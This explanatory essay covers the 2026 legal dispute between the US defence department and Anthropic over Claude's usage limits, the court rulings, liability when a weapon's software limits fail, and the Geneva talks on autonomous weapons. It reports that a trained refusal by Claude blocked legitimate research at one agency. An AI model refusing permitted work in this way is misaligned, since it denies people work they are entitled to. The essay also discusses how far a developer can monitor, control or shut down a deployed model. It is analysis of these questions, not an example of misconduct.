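In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, and the AI company Anthropic disputed who may impose a limit stricter than the law. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute arose.

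Anthropic's terms for the department always prohibited two uses: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to declare it a supply chain risk if it refused, and raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk.

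One of the limits at issue was Anthropic's usage policy. A usage policy is a company's list of what customers may do with its product, and it binds customers once they agree to it. Anthropic's version for the department had fewer restrictions than its commercial one. The district court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department used the model. If an officer had connected Claude to a weapon, the policy would not have stopped the weapon from firing.

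Technical limits work without anyone having to agree to them at the time of use. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and the commercial version also has safeguards that can intervene during use. The version for national security agencies records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the safeguard cannot interrupt the model. It was also undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. To change the restrictions, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud suppliers would test before use.

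Anthropic argued that a developer knows best where its product fails. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the proposed limits were based on what the company knew about how its models behave. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

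The department held that it must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools, according to the summary in the March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael stated that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

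Each side has a strong point about a different question. Claude's developer has better evidence than most generals on the factual question of whether Claude can recognise an ambulance. How much risk a country should accept in war is a political decision, and only the elected government answers to voters for it. But "all lawful uses" leaves the department's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, and anyone harmed by a strike would have little chance of challenging them in court. A supplier that refuses adds one more party who can object, though this check is fragile, since Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

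One of these was OpenAI, which announced an agreement with the department around the time of the break. In an internal memo summarised in the district court's order, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had allegedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his remark is weak evidence of what the layer does. If the layer is software that can block a request, it is a kind of technical limit that Anthropic lacked, and its value would depend on who runs it and whether the department can switch it off.

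### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The statute before her defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic fitted this description. She added that nobody disputed that the department could choose its suppliers.

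A month later, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other statute. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, that statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The company's motive made no difference, although ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions".

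In its brief, quoted by MLex, Anthropic described the dispute as one over "two narrow contractual restrictions". The appeals court looked instead at what the company can do through training. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the court had asked whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. Both descriptions are accurate, because Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model but decides how the next one behaves.

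The courts also weighed the same incidents differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. In the district court's account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had asked about an operation, but Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Even on this account, the department had seen a trained refusal block legitimate work, which is a reasonable concern for an army.

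The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute covered only hostile or deceptive manipulation. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions in good faith. The National Law Review adds that a company able to send software updates might also qualify, since an update can change how a product works. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials argued in a court filing that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

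The ruling should not stop the department from ordering a weapon with legal limits built in, because the department has no reason to fear a supplier that installs the limits the department requested. But the ruling makes it risky for a supplier to add a limit on its own initiative. For example, a company that trained a targeting model to refuse strikes within a greater distance of hospitals than IHL requires might face exclusion for doing so.

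On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. Neither court decided whether using a language model in an autonomous weapon would comply with IHL.

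### When a limit fails or someone removes it

A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify the individual at fault. If a strike breaks IHL, the state owes reparation even if a typist caused it by entering 10 metres instead of 100. Responsibility still requires a breach, and an honest mistake made after proper precautions may not be one.

Criminal responsibility is narrower because it depends on what a person knew and intended. The table applies the usual rules to hypothetical cases in which the limit around the clinic fails and a strike kills patients.

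| What happened | Commander | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser missed a tent hospital, after thorough testing and a careful launch | Probably no crime | Probably no crime |
| The commander lowered the limit, knowing the clinic was full, in order to hit it | War crime | None, unless someone at the company knowingly helped |
| An engineer mistyped the distance and nobody noticed | None, if the commander had no reason to suspect it | Negligence at most, under national law |
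| The company deleted the check in an update to improve the hit rate, and told nobody | None, if the commander relied on it reasonably | Possibly criminal, if people there knew what would follow |
| The ministry ordered the removal, and the commander knew and launched beside the clinic | Depends on the harm and advantage expected | Depends on what the company knew |

The hardest case for a criminal court is a commander who does not want to kill civilians but launches a weapon among civilian traffic, knowing that a third of its strikes will hit the wrong object. A war crime usually requires intent. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, and the answer may differ between courts.

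The doctrine of command responsibility does not easily fill this gap. It holds commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to act. A munition can't commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if some person under the commander did.

Developers would be even harder to prosecute. McFarland and Tim McCormack have pointed out that developers usually finish their work before a conflict starts, while a war crime must be linked to an armed conflict. Updates weaken this obstacle, because a company that sends new software every week is still working on the weapon during the war.

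Victims could sue the company instead, but American law gives military suppliers a strong defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect under state law if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not. If the ministry specifies 100 metres and the company builds exactly that, responsibility moves towards the ministry. The company's protection is weaker if the ministry asked only for a munition that respects the law.

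The state therefore has good reason to record each limit and who approved it, so that investigators can identify the person who made the choice. A company that must disclose known dangers to keep its legal defence also has a reason to report a weak recogniser.

### What states decided in Geneva

International negotiations have not yet settled any of these questions. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended early on 21 November 2026. Anews reports that the conference gave the group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form. The conference did not promise a binding protocol, though one remains possible.

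According to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly resolution the month before.

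Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that before the conference the experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be binding. Their 2023 report listed ways for states to limit autonomous weapons when necessary, including restricting an operation's targets, duration and area, and fitting weapons with self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. That report is not binding, and no treaty in force requires an autonomous weapon to contain software that checks a strike against IHL.

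If the new instrument does require built-in limits, they would most likely be limits on area and time, which engineers can test. The drafters would also have to address how those limits could be removed. A state could show an inspector a munition with a 100-metre limit and load different software the next day, whereas nobody can restore a scattered mine's dead battery by radio. A useful rule would therefore have to cover software updates as well as the weapon as it left the factory.
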